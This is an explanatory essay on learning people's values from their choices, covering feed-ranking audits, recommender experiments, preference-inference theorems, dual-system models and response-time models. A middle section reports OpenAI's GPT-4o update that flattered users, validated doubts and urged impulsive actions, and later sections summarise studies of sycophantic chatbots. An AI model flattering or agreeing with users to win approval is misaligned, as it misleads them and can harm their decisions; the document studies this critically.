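A later audit makes the speed of users' reactions look less important. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition, caring or personal security, and compared them with the values that 715 American users said they held. Users tended to follow accounts whose posts matched their own values (average correlation 0.30), but the correlation between users' values and those X's algorithm promoted was −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly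 positive.

Epstein and colleagues also found that users' likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well. Replies matched them less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). This suggests that quick reactions were not the main problem, because a like takes a fraction of a second and a reply usually takes longer.

A better explanation is that people often reply to object. According to Epstein and colleagues, X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argues with a post may get more posts like it. The algorithm would not account for why the user replied. The evidence is thin, though, because only 6.8% (about 65) of the 961 likes, reposts and replies the researchers recorded from 149 people were replies. They say the mechanism still needs to be tested in an experiment.

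Incentives probably matter too, since X sells advertising and arguments keep people on the site. But these incentives may not rule out change, because experts from seven platforms agreed at a workshop that Milli and colleagues describe that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to stay.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built and compared two recommenders. First, 898 people looked at 52 social media posts of news articles and rated both how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's responses to the other 42.

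In the main experiment, 6,488 new people responded to those 42 posts and received one recommendation from the remaining ten. Some got the article that the "actual" model predicted they would most want to read, some got the one that the "ideal" model predicted they would ideally most want to read, and some got a random one. Both kinds of personalized recommendation did better than the random ones on every measure. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. In this group, the "ideal" model was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the "actual" model was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal.

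People then chose between the recommended article and a random draw from the ten, though in the end everyone read the recommended one.

| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
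| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People also said they would pay about 19% more per month for the service that recommended by ideal preferences.

A recommender that learned only from the clicks would have chosen the scandal. People enjoyed the articles it picked but didn't think those articles had done them as much good. The ratings differed because the questions differed, not because of speed. People gave both ratings in the same survey, and Khambatta and colleagues never hurried anyone. A system that learns from clicks misses users' judgments of how much good an article did them, which they can give if asked.

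The word "ideally" may also prompt people to give answers that sound respectable. Someone who thinks they ought to read about pensions might say that they ideally want to, and later that the article left them better off, without having thought for long about either claim. Participants' willingness to pay is harder to explain this way, but the payment was hypothetical, and the increase in willingness to use the service again was small.

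Incentives could explain why few platforms work this way, though they don't explain people's answers. A company that earns money from each click would see clicks fall by 12 points immediately, and might have to wait for any gain in loyalty.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

In the best-known case involving a chatbot, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and users found that it flattered them. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

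In a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It gave more detail in a longer post on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

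A made-up example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a plain answer 1 point above a flattering one, while thumbs-up data score the flattering one 2 points higher. If the thumbs-up data get 10% of the weight, the plain answer wins by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. At 40%, it loses by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so training now favors the flattering answer even though the ratings are the same. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights. It called its account an early assessment and said that changes to how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations may also have contributed.

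Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI sided with them over the testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trials relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings that OpenAI had just added to training, so they were poorly suited to revealing problems with those ratings.

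After the rollback, OpenAI said it would change its feedback collection to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It promised to steer the model away from sycophancy in training and to let users choose among several personalities. In the second post, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also said behaviour problems could now block a release even when user trials looked good.

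The posts don't show how long people took over their ratings or whether the same people later regretted them, so the phrase "short-term feedback" isn't evidence of haste. Missing information seems a better explanation. Users rated answers before living with the results, and even someone who thinks for ten minutes before pressing thumbs-up doesn't know how the advice will turn out. OpenAI, for its part, had no measure of sycophancy to compare with the ratings. Commercial pressure may have made it easier for the company to trust favorable results, but the posts don't show whether it did.

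### How much flattery do users like?

Recent experiments suggest that most people like agreement only up to a point, so a system that learns from their ratings won't necessarily learn to flatter them. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), researchers wrote answers to people in personal and workplace conflicts at five levels, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Ratings tended to rise from the critical answers to the neutral or affirming ones, then fall once the answers became openly sycophantic. Perceived warmth mostly followed the same pattern, except that in conflicts in personal relationships the most sycophantic answers seemed warmer again, perhaps because people read them as taking their side.

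Going by those results, a chatbot that learned from ratings would mostly drift towards mild agreement, which is harder to notice than gushing. The ratings in Naveed and Fain's experiment are consistent with this. The ordinary chatbot, which already agreed with users fairly often, had the highest average satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26) of the four versions tested. The version that put accuracy first averaged 3.76 and 3.73. People who talked to it were also more likely to become less confident in their opinions, although that result is less certain after correction for the number of tests. Some of the low ratings may reflect discomfort at being challenged, and people gave them before they had much time to decide whether the challenge was fair.

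What people want from a conversation also matters. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people tried three assistants, and just over half chose to carry on with the sycophantic one. Neither the topic nor the order of the assistants made a significant difference to their choice. Those who preferred the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The two groups may have been choosing well by different standards, one wanting company and the other a second opinion, but a count of their choices would not show this.

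None of these experiments varied how long people had to judge, so they can't show that hurry makes flattery attractive. The 500 people had also tried all three styles before choosing, so they knew what each was like to talk to, but not what would happen if they followed the advice. That lack of knowledge may matter more than hurry. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, reports that the research behind *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that sycophantic answers could make people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict or to repair it. Only the user rated the answers, not the other person in the conflict, who would have noticed this effect.

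## Can behaviour alone separate the two?

More data alone can't solve the inversion problem. Even with every choice a rater ever made, quick and slow, a company would have to assume something about how the rater turns values into choices before it could infer those values. With the right assumptions, a learner can sometimes split the rater's choices into two components, but it can't tell from the choices which component the rater endorses.

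### One pattern of behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things. The *reward function* R gives each action in each situation a number for how well it serves the person's goals. The *planner* p is the process that turns those goals into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's behaviour, π:

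p(R) = π

The learner sees a person's behaviour, π, and wants to know their goals, R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any goals, some planner produces that behaviour from those goals. Their proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the goals are. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goals.

This may look like a trick, since nobody believes in a planner like that. But more ordinary planners cause the same trouble. Take the rater for whom hurry added 2 points to praise, so that the plain correction about the Great Wall won 27% of the time instead of 73%. The same percentages would result if the flattering answer were really worth 1 point more and thinking added 2 points to the plain one, because accuracy is easier to put into words than warmth. Either way, the plain answer is 1 point behind when the rater hurries and 1 point ahead when they don't. There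 are stranger explanations too:

| What the rater values | How the rater gets from values to choices |
|---|---|
| The plain answer, by 1 point | Hurry adds 2 points to praise |
| The flattering answer, by 1 point | Thinking adds 2 points to whatever is easy to justify |
| Praise when hurried, accuracy when not | No bias at all |
| Nothing | Pure habit, which differs with the time available |
| The exact opposite of the first row | Reverses the values, then chooses as in the first row |

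The second row is close to Wilson and colleagues' explanation for why women who gave reasons chose posters they later liked less. So even collecting both answers in a two-response experiment doesn't show which condition distorted the rater's judgement.

Asking the rater only produces more behaviour, and a planner that makes people say respectable things could explain any reply. A learner should usually believe a rater who says "I was rushed, and I stand by my second answer", but doing so relies on an assumption about people that did not come from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake.

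Other ambiguities in value inference are milder. Doubling all of a person's rewards, for example, leaves their ranking of options unchanged, so a learner doesn't need to detect it. Observing people in more settings can also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, cites a proof that if the settings differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, a learner can apply what it has inferred to new settings without knowing the rewards exactly. More settings would not remove Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because they already assume the learner knows everything the person does in every situation.

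### Why the simplest explanation does not win

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the goals. They found three absurd explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person has no goals and simply behaves as they do.
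- The person always does what they most want, and at each moment wants only to do what they in fact do.
- The person always does what they least want, and at each moment wants only to avoid what they in fact do.

Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these three contain very little else. A sensible explanation must also specify how far each choice falls short of the person's goals, which takes a lot of detail. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of that bias would need to state how strong it is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A learner that penalises length would count all this detail against the sensible explanation.

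A learner that favours simple explanations can't even distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites. If a planner and a set of goals fit the behaviour, so do the opposite goals paired with a planner that reverses them, and the program for this second pair is barely longer.

The results about the absurd and reversed explanations are theorems, though they depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation was a single symbol, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. They conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, but give only informal arguments for this. They also find that penalising slow programs doesn't remove the problem.

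There is still hope for value inference, because people constantly infer one another's goals and often agree. To do so, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out that her cards are probably better. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals both explain the call. Seeing whether Alice had calculated the odds or studied Bob's manner would help, if the observer understood what those steps meant to her. Watching her play when she already knows Bob's cards would also help, but interpreting what she does still requires many assumptions about people.

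### Donuts and kale

One assumption a learner could make is that each choice is a compromise between two systems. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, works out what follows. A person on a diet chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie, which have different values for the two systems:

| | Value to System 1, r₁ | Value to System 2, r₂ |
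|---|---|---|
| Donut | 1 | −1 |
| Kale smoothie | 0 | 1 |

Going against System 1 takes effort. The cost of that effort is ψ times the value that System 1 loses, where ψ measures how hard the person finds self-control. The person picks the snack with the highest value of

V = r₂ − ψ × (System 1's loss)

The donut involves no loss to System 1, so V is −1. The kale smoothie involves a loss of 1, so V is 1 − ψ. The person therefore chooses the kale smoothie only if ψ is at most 2.

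An observer could not detect the two systems from a single choice of snack. If ψ is 5, the donut scores −1 and the smoothie −4, so the donut is 3 points ahead. It would also be 3 points ahead for someone with no inner conflict who valued the donut at 4 and the smoothie at 1.

The difference shows when people choose in advance. Peysakhovich assumes that delayed rewards lose value faster for System 1 than for System 2. Suppose a day's delay multiplies rewards by 0.6 for System 1 and by 0.99 for System 2. When a person chooses today what to eat tomorrow, the temptation shrinks more than the benefit, so the highest ψ at which they choose kale rises from 2 to 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. Someone with ψ = 3 would eat a donut today and order kale for tomorrow. A person with one stable set of values who discounted every day of delay by the same percentage would not do both.

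Choices that restrict one's own later choices are therefore some of the best behavioural evidence of conflict. The owner of Kleinberg and colleagues' smart pantry provided such evidence by buying only small bags of Doritos. But the inference assumes that the two systems discount the future at different rates, because if the rates were equal, the dieter would behave exactly like someone with a single set of values.

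Peysakhovich then simulated people walking around a grid that contained one donut and one smoothie. He set ψ at 5, kept the discount rates of 0.6 and 0.99, and generated 50 slightly random walks from every starting square. He also gave the learners the true discount rates. Standard inference, which assumes one set of values, assigned donuts a positive value because nothing else could explain why people ate the donut whenever they started close to it. An assistant that relied on this result would give them a donut rather than nothing, which would make them worse off by System 2's values.

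Peysakhovich had simulated two kinds of people. In the "naive" kind, the cost of self-control at each step is calculated as if the person will give in from the next step on. Every step near the donut then takes effort, so these people keep well away from it. In the "sophisticated" kind, the cost depends on what the person will actually do later, and these people pass one square from the donut. He fitted each model to both:

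| | Standard inference | Naive two-system model | Sophisticated two-system model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive people | Wrong | Right | Right order of preference |
| Sophisticated people | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

A learner that correctly assumes two systems can still reach the wrong conclusion if it is wrong about how they interact. Peysakhovich says it is an open question which version describes real people better.

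"Right" in this table means that the learner recovered System 2's values, which Peysakhovich explicitly assumes are the person's true ones. That assumption fits most dieters. But someone trying to get over an obsession with dieting could have the same numbers and make the same choices, and would say that the urge to refuse the donut was the problem.

### How wrong can the model of a person be?

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error does. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that where actions vary continuously, as in steering, a model can be almost perfectly accurate about a person's behaviour and still lead to a very large error about their goals. Their proof uses a hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset, a coincidence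 they think is unlikely in practice.

The good news is a limit on the error that holds under an extra condition:

average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of behaviour

The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that making an option more valuable never makes a person less likely to choose it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate has improved. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the learner moves away from the best-fitting values. If the condition holds, improving the model of behaviour lowers the upper limit on the error in the inferred values.

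Simulations with two familiar biases, overestimating one's control over events and caring too much about immediate rewards, fitted this pattern. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The learner had to infer the pad's location from their steering, and its estimates improved as its model of the players became more realistic. This result is encouraging, but it comes from ten people playing one game, and the learner had only one number to infer.

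Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single set of values fits the data best, which is rarely true, and leave open how often the log-concavity condition holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between two sets of numbers, because two sets can be very close and still imply opposite rankings of a person's options.

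Suppose the plain answer is really worth 1 point more than the one with praise, and the learner doesn't know that the rater adds a bonus for praise when hurried. If the bonus is 0.9 points, the learner infers that the plain answer is better by 0.1, but if the bonus is 1.1, it infers that the plain answer is worse by 0.1. The error is only 0.2 points larger in the second case, but a chatbot trained on that estimate would give the wrong answer.

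When Skalse and Abate measured error by how the inferred values rank different ways of behaving, they found that very mild mistakes in the model could cause very large errors. Their results concern what a learner can guarantee, so they don't contradict the Lunar Lander experiment, in which the learner did well without a guarantee. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also shows that most models of behaviour are not robust to a wrong discount rate, which makes Peysakhovich's decision to supply the true rates important.

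Ignoring a bias can also harm inference more than the bias does. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), a learner that knew which bias a person had could infer their goals fairly well, sometimes better than it could from a perfectly rational person, but a learner that treated every departure from rationality as random noise did much worse. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. A learner that assumes the person planned ahead will conclude that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

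### Inferring the bias along with the preference

A learner doesn't have to decide in advance which bias a person has. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a learner that starts with a large range of possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how randomly they choose and how they respond to delay. The learner then calculates how likely each one would have been to make the choices it observed.

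Some of the possible people are impatient in a way that leads them to change their plans. A reward after a delay of d days counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. A person with k = 1 prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because today these are worth about $3.44 and $3.23. On day 30, the person will prefer the $100.

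In one of their examples, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, comes to a donut shop on the way and goes in. If she hadn't preferred the café when she set out, she would have gone straight to another donut shop nearer her starting point. The learner infers either that she chooses very randomly or that she likes the café somewhat more and failed to foresee the temptation. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop, which would make little sense if she simply wanted the nearest meal.

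The learner also saw a person eat donuts on two occasions and make Beth's detour to the café on a third. It gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. A version that left out impatience inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, 54% said the person preferred the café. Both figures are close to an even split, so they are weak evidence that the person did prefer it. But the result shows that a learner can weigh one revealing choice against two ordinary ones.

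People's explanations of the choices depended on what else they knew. In one experiment, all 120 participants first saw the person choose the café twice. Those who then saw Alice's route rated temptation as the best explanation. In another experiment, 31 people saw her route without that history and more often suggested that she preferred that particular donut shop or didn't know about the closer one. The learner likewise rated those explanations above temptation.

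Behaviour can sometimes rule out a particular planner. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver with limited attention. A standard learner couldn't reproduce the driver's behaviour, even when it was given the driver's true rewards and could add a further reward and adjust the noise and the discount rate. A result like this rules out one explanation, but many others may still fit.

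Evans and colleagues' method also contains normative assumptions. They treat a person's preferences as what remains after removing the effects of delay, so impatience always counts as a bias rather than part of what the person wants. They checked the learner's conclusions against ordinary people's judgements, and they say the field needs a better standard. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning people's biases assume that the way a person chooses stays fixed. A rater who becomes wary of flattery after a year of bad advice would break that assumption.

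### Recovering a ranking from choices

Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, make stronger assumptions and get a much stronger result. In their model, a person's slow thinking follows a fixed ranking and always picks the best option available. Fast thinking picks each option in proportion to a fixed weight, which might reflect how eye-catching or familiar it is. Slow thinking governs a choice with probability α, and fast thinking governs it otherwise:

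P(x) = (1 − α) × w(x)/(total weight of the options) + α, if x is the best option available

For any other option, the final α drops out. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that if someone's choices fit this model, only one combination of α, ranking and weights can produce them (the overall scale of the weights is arbitrary). In statistical terms, all three are *identifiable*. A learner needs to know only how often the person picks each option from every set of two or three.

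Suppose a rater sees three answers to the Great Wall question: a plain correction (A), a friendlier but vaguer correction (B) and the flattering answer with the error (C). The slow ranking is A, then B, then C. The fast weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so praise wins most often when the rater doesn't think. With α = 0.4, the rater chooses as follows:

| Answers shown | Picks A | Picks B | Picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
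| A, B and C | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| A and B | 64% | 36% | |
| A and C | 57.1% | | 42.9% |
| B and C | | 62.5% | 37.5% |

A learner that sees only this table can work backwards, starting with the ranking. If the rater used fast weights alone, adding a third answer would never change the odds between the other two, but here it does. Adding C raises the odds of A over B from 1.8 to 2.9, and adding B raises the odds of A over C from 1.3 to 1.7. In this model, only the top-ranked answer gains on each rival when the other is added, so A ranks first. Adding A lowers the odds of B over C from 1.7 to 0.6, so B must get the slow-thinking bonus when A is absent and lose it when A is present. B therefore ranks above C.

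When the rater sees all three answers, slow thinking always picks A, so every choice of B or C is fast. The rater picks B 18% of the time and C 30% of the time, so their fast weights are in a ratio of 3 to 5.

That ratio gives α. If the rater always chose fast between B and C, C would win five times in eight, or 62.5% of the time. It wins only 37.5% of the time because slow thinking never picks C over B. So 37.5% = (1 − α) × 62.5%, which gives 1 − α = 0.6 and α = 0.4. Slow thinking therefore accounts for 40 of A's 52 percentage points in the first row. The other 12 come from fast thinking, so the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 12 to 18 to 30, or 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

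The method can overturn conclusions based on simple counts. Masatlioglu and Vu give an example with four options in which α is 0.2, the top-ranked option has a fast weight of 0.1, and the others have 0.3 each. People pick the top-ranked option only 40% of the time from any pair that includes it, and less often than either rival from any three. Anyone counting these choices would rank it last. The model identifies it as the best, and predicts that people will pick it most often when all four are available (28% of the time, against 24% for each of the others).

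Chatbot developers could not apply this to most of their data, because raters usually compare two answers at a time, and pairs alone do not reveal the ranking. The estimates also need a lot of data. With 100 choices from each set of answers in the table, random variation would typically shift the estimate of α by about 0.1, so a true value of 0.4 could easily come out as 0.3 or 0.5.

### Whose ranking is it?

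The theorem also leaves open what the ranking represents. Masatlioglu and Vu note that the same formula describes someone who receives a recommended ranking and follows it with probability α. Suppose the rater's employer issues a style guide that ranks plain corrections above friendly ones and friendly ones above flattery. The rater follows it 40% of the time and otherwise goes by feel. The table of choices would be the same, so a learner would recover the employer's ranking and might report it as the rater's considered judgement. The table would also be the same for a crowd in which 40% of people always followed the ranking and 60% never did.

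The model's success with real data doesn't show that the choosers were reflecting, either. Masatlioglu and Vu fitted it to several sets of choices, and it usually did as well as or better than standard models. One set came from frogs choosing mates. The model explained the frogs' choices better than the standard models did, but few people would conclude that the frogs were reflecting on their options.

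In another dataset, 88 people chose between sums of money at different delays, from 7 Dutch guilders in one week to 10 guilders in seven weeks. Masatlioglu and Vu assumed a slow ranking that put the earliest payment first, because that was the most common pattern in individuals' choices. The model fitted very well, with α at 0.625 and the largest fast weight on the latest payment, 10 guilders. Here the "slow" component is the impatient one, while in Peysakhovich's model impatience belongs to System 1. Both models can fit because the modellers choose which component to call slow.

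The theorem also depends on α being the same for every set of options. People may well think harder about some choices than others, and if α can vary freely, the ranking may no longer be identifiable. Masatlioglu and Vu give the example of someone who picks each of three options a third of the time when all are available, but in pairs picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 75% of the time. At least three different rankings fit these choices, and for any two options the rankings disagree about which is better. They recover a unique ranking by assuming that fast and slow thinking put the options in the same order, so their method can't show where the two disagree.

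In *Dual Decision Processes*, the economist Francesco Cerigioni (2021) identifies deliberate choices differently, by assuming that people repeat what they did before when a new problem is similar enough to an old one, and choose consciously when it isn't. A learner could then give more weight to choices that past habits can't explain, such as the rater's verdicts on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. But a conscientious rater is also most likely to look up the style guide when a prompt is unfamiliar. To find out whether the ranking is the rater's own or the employer's, someone would have to look beyond the choices, perhaps at how long the rater took over them, or at whether the rater still defends the ranking after leaving the job.

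## Does the time a person takes show whether they reflected?

Response time, the time between seeing a question and answering it, is very easy to record, but a quick answer can be interpreted in two opposite ways. A common dual-process interpretation is that the person didn't stop to think, so a learner should give the answer less weight. Under the standard mathematical model of quick choices, a quick answer instead indicates a strong preference and should get more weight.

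### Evidence and boundaries

That model is the *drift-diffusion model*, which goes back to work by the psychologist Roger Ratcliff in 1978. For the rater with two answers about the Great Wall, it works like this:

1. The rater reads both answers, which takes time but doesn't affect the choice.
2. The rater starts a mental tally at zero. Evidence for the plain answer moves the tally up, and evidence for the flattering one moves it down. On average it moves at a rate v, the difference in value between the answers, but random noise also pushes it about.
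3. If the tally reaches an upper boundary, a, the rater picks the plain answer. If it reaches −a first, the rater picks the flattering one.

A cautious rater has a high a and so waits for more evidence. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas for the simplest version:

P(plain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

Mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av), or a² when v = 0

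The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry rule with the scores multiplied by 2a, so the model keeps the usual account of choices and adds a prediction about times. Here are some examples, in units that make an evenly balanced choice take 4 seconds when a = 1:

| Rater | v | a | Picks the better answer | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
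| No preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 4.0 s |
| Weak preference | 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 3.9 s |
| Strong preference | 2 | 1 | 98.2% | 1.9 s |
| Very strong preference | 4 | 1 | 99.97% | 1.0 s |
| Weak preference, careless | 0.2 | 0.5 | 55% | 1.0 s |

Telling a strong preference from a very strong one would take many choices, because the rater picks the better answer at least 98% of the time either way. But the response times differ by a factor of two, so they help most when choices are nearly unanimous.

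A single timed rating would not distinguish a rater with a very strong preference from a careless rater with hardly any, because both take one second. Asking each of them the same question many times would reveal the difference.

### A head start for praise

Carelessness, like any random noise, can't make the worse answer win most of the time, but an instant attraction to praise can. Suppose this attraction starts the tally halfway to the flattering boundary, while the evidence favours the plain answer, with v = 0.5 and a = 1. The head start reduces the plain answer's chance of winning from 73% to 46%. Flattering picks take 2.1 seconds on average and plain ones take 4.7. If the rater becomes twice as cautious, the plain answer wins 79% of the time, because the head start covers less of the distance to the boundary.

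This rater seems to have a gut reaction that careful thought overrides, but the model contains only one process. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) note in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* that single-process models can include such biases. The flattering picks are quick because of the head start, and a learner that doesn't account for it will infer a strong preference from their speed.

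### Fast selfishness and fast generosity

Krajbich and colleagues mainly object to concluding that one kind of choice is intuitive because people make it faster. People choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option, so the result depends on what the experimenter offers. If one experimenter offers fine ales and cheap bourbons, people will choose ale faster. Another who offers cheap ales and fine bourbons will find the opposite. Neither result shows which drink people favour by instinct.

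In one of their experiments, 25 people made 70 choices between a selfish division of money and a more generous one. They chose selfishly 64% of the time, and selfish choices took 2.8 seconds while generous ones took 3.1. The researchers estimated how much each person valued money for the other player, then compared choices in which one option was better by the same amount. The difference in speed disappeared, so it isn't good evidence that selfishness is intuitive.

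Researchers could also create a difference in speed by selecting which choices to analyze. In a set of 216 choices between $25 now and a larger sum later, 41 people took about equally long over patient and impatient choices. When the researchers kept only the 140 choices in which $25 now was relatively attractive, impatient choices were significantly faster than patient ones.

The most direct test reused the group project from Rand, Greene and Nowak's 2012 study of cooperation, in which people who decided quickly had given more. This time 175 people each made the decision three times, with different returns on what they gave:

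| Return to each of the four members per unit given | Average share given | Quicker half gave | Slower half gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 (as in the 2012 study) | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The middle difference could be due to chance, but the other two are significant and have opposite signs. If generosity were simply the fast response, the quicker half should have given more in every row.

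Krajbich and colleagues say that their results don't bear directly on experiments that impose deadlines. Their correction for strength of preference is also limited, because they estimated each person's preferences from the same choices they were timing, so a strong impulse would count as a strong preference. They showed that selfish choices were no faster than equally attractive generous ones, but not whether people would endorse either.

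*The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, cites a similar result by Merkel and Lohse, who found no sign that fairness is intuitive once they accounted for how hard people found each choice. It also cites Myrseth and Wollbrant's warning that the faster of two groups may still have had time to deliberate.

A slow answer also doesn't show that someone reflected well. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) timed 391 people on a test of three questions like the bat-and-ball problem and found only a weak correlation between time and accuracy.

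In *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) reply to Krajbich and colleagues and defend dual-process research. They agree that nobody should label an answer intuitive just because it was fast, but they think times are useful when researchers compare the *same* answer in two versions of a problem. Suppose a man comes from a group of 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, but his description sounds like an engineer's. In one study of such problems, people who gave the answer that fit the description took about five seconds longer when the group's make-up favoured the other answer than when it favoured the same one. As with the trays of marbles, some of these people had presumably noticed the conflict.

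With a less lopsided group, such as 700 lawyers and 300 engineers, that delay shrinks. People who answer according to the group sizes take equally long with either group. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that fewer people notice the milder conflict, while those who override the description need the same time to do it. They accept that a single-process model can explain the basic delay, but think it explains the full pattern less well.

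A chatbot company could make the same comparison. If raters who pick a flattering answer take longer when it contains an error than when it doesn't, some of them probably noticed the error and picked the answer anyway.

### What times add to choices

Economists have a separate reason to want response times. A person who picks x over y 60% of the time may still value y more on average. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) give the example of someone whose appetite for risk varies from one occasion to the next. Offered a sure payment of 1 or a 5% chance of 20, the person takes the sure payment 60% of the time. But when they want the gamble, they tend to want it a lot, so they value it slightly more on average. Anyone who saw only the choices and assumed that the variation was symmetrical would wrongly conclude that the person values the sure payment more.

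Times can help because strong feelings should produce quick choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x has at least as high an average value as y if

p × F_x(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_y(t) at every time t

where p is how often the person picks x, and F_x(t) is the share of those picks made by time t. In other words, if one stopped the clock at any moment and counted the choices made so far, x would never be behind. The proof requires no assumption about the shape of the random variation. It does require that a larger difference in value, as the person feels it at that moment, always produces a faster choice.

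That assumption fails for the rater with the head start. Flattering picks lead at every moment, so anyone applying the test would conclude that this rater values flattery more, although the evidence favours the plain answer. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that impulsive tendencies are a complication.

If the variation is symmetrical, times can also reveal preferences between options that a person has never compared. Someone who slowly picks z over x but quickly picks z over y probably prefers x to y, because x came closer to beating z. The right measure of speed depends on how often z wins. If z wins 75% of the time, the learner should use the time by which the person had made the quickest third of their picks for z, rather than the average time, which can mislead. The published version, *Time Will Tell* (2021), also reports that the method predicts choices accurately.

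Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used people's choices and response times to study circular preferences. They concluded that a substantial share of the circular choices in two datasets reflected genuine preferences that no model of noisy but consistent choice could explain. People may not endorse a preference that is genuine in this sense. The students in Benjamin and colleagues' study, for example, usually gave up their circular preferences once they saw them.

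### Training reward models on response times

In the simplest drift-diffusion model with a = 1, a learner can recover the strength of a preference by dividing the average choice by the average time:

v = E[Y] / E[T]

Here Y is +1 for a plain pick and −1 for a flattering one, and T is the decision time in the model's units. For the strong preference in the first table, this gives 0.964/0.482 = 2.

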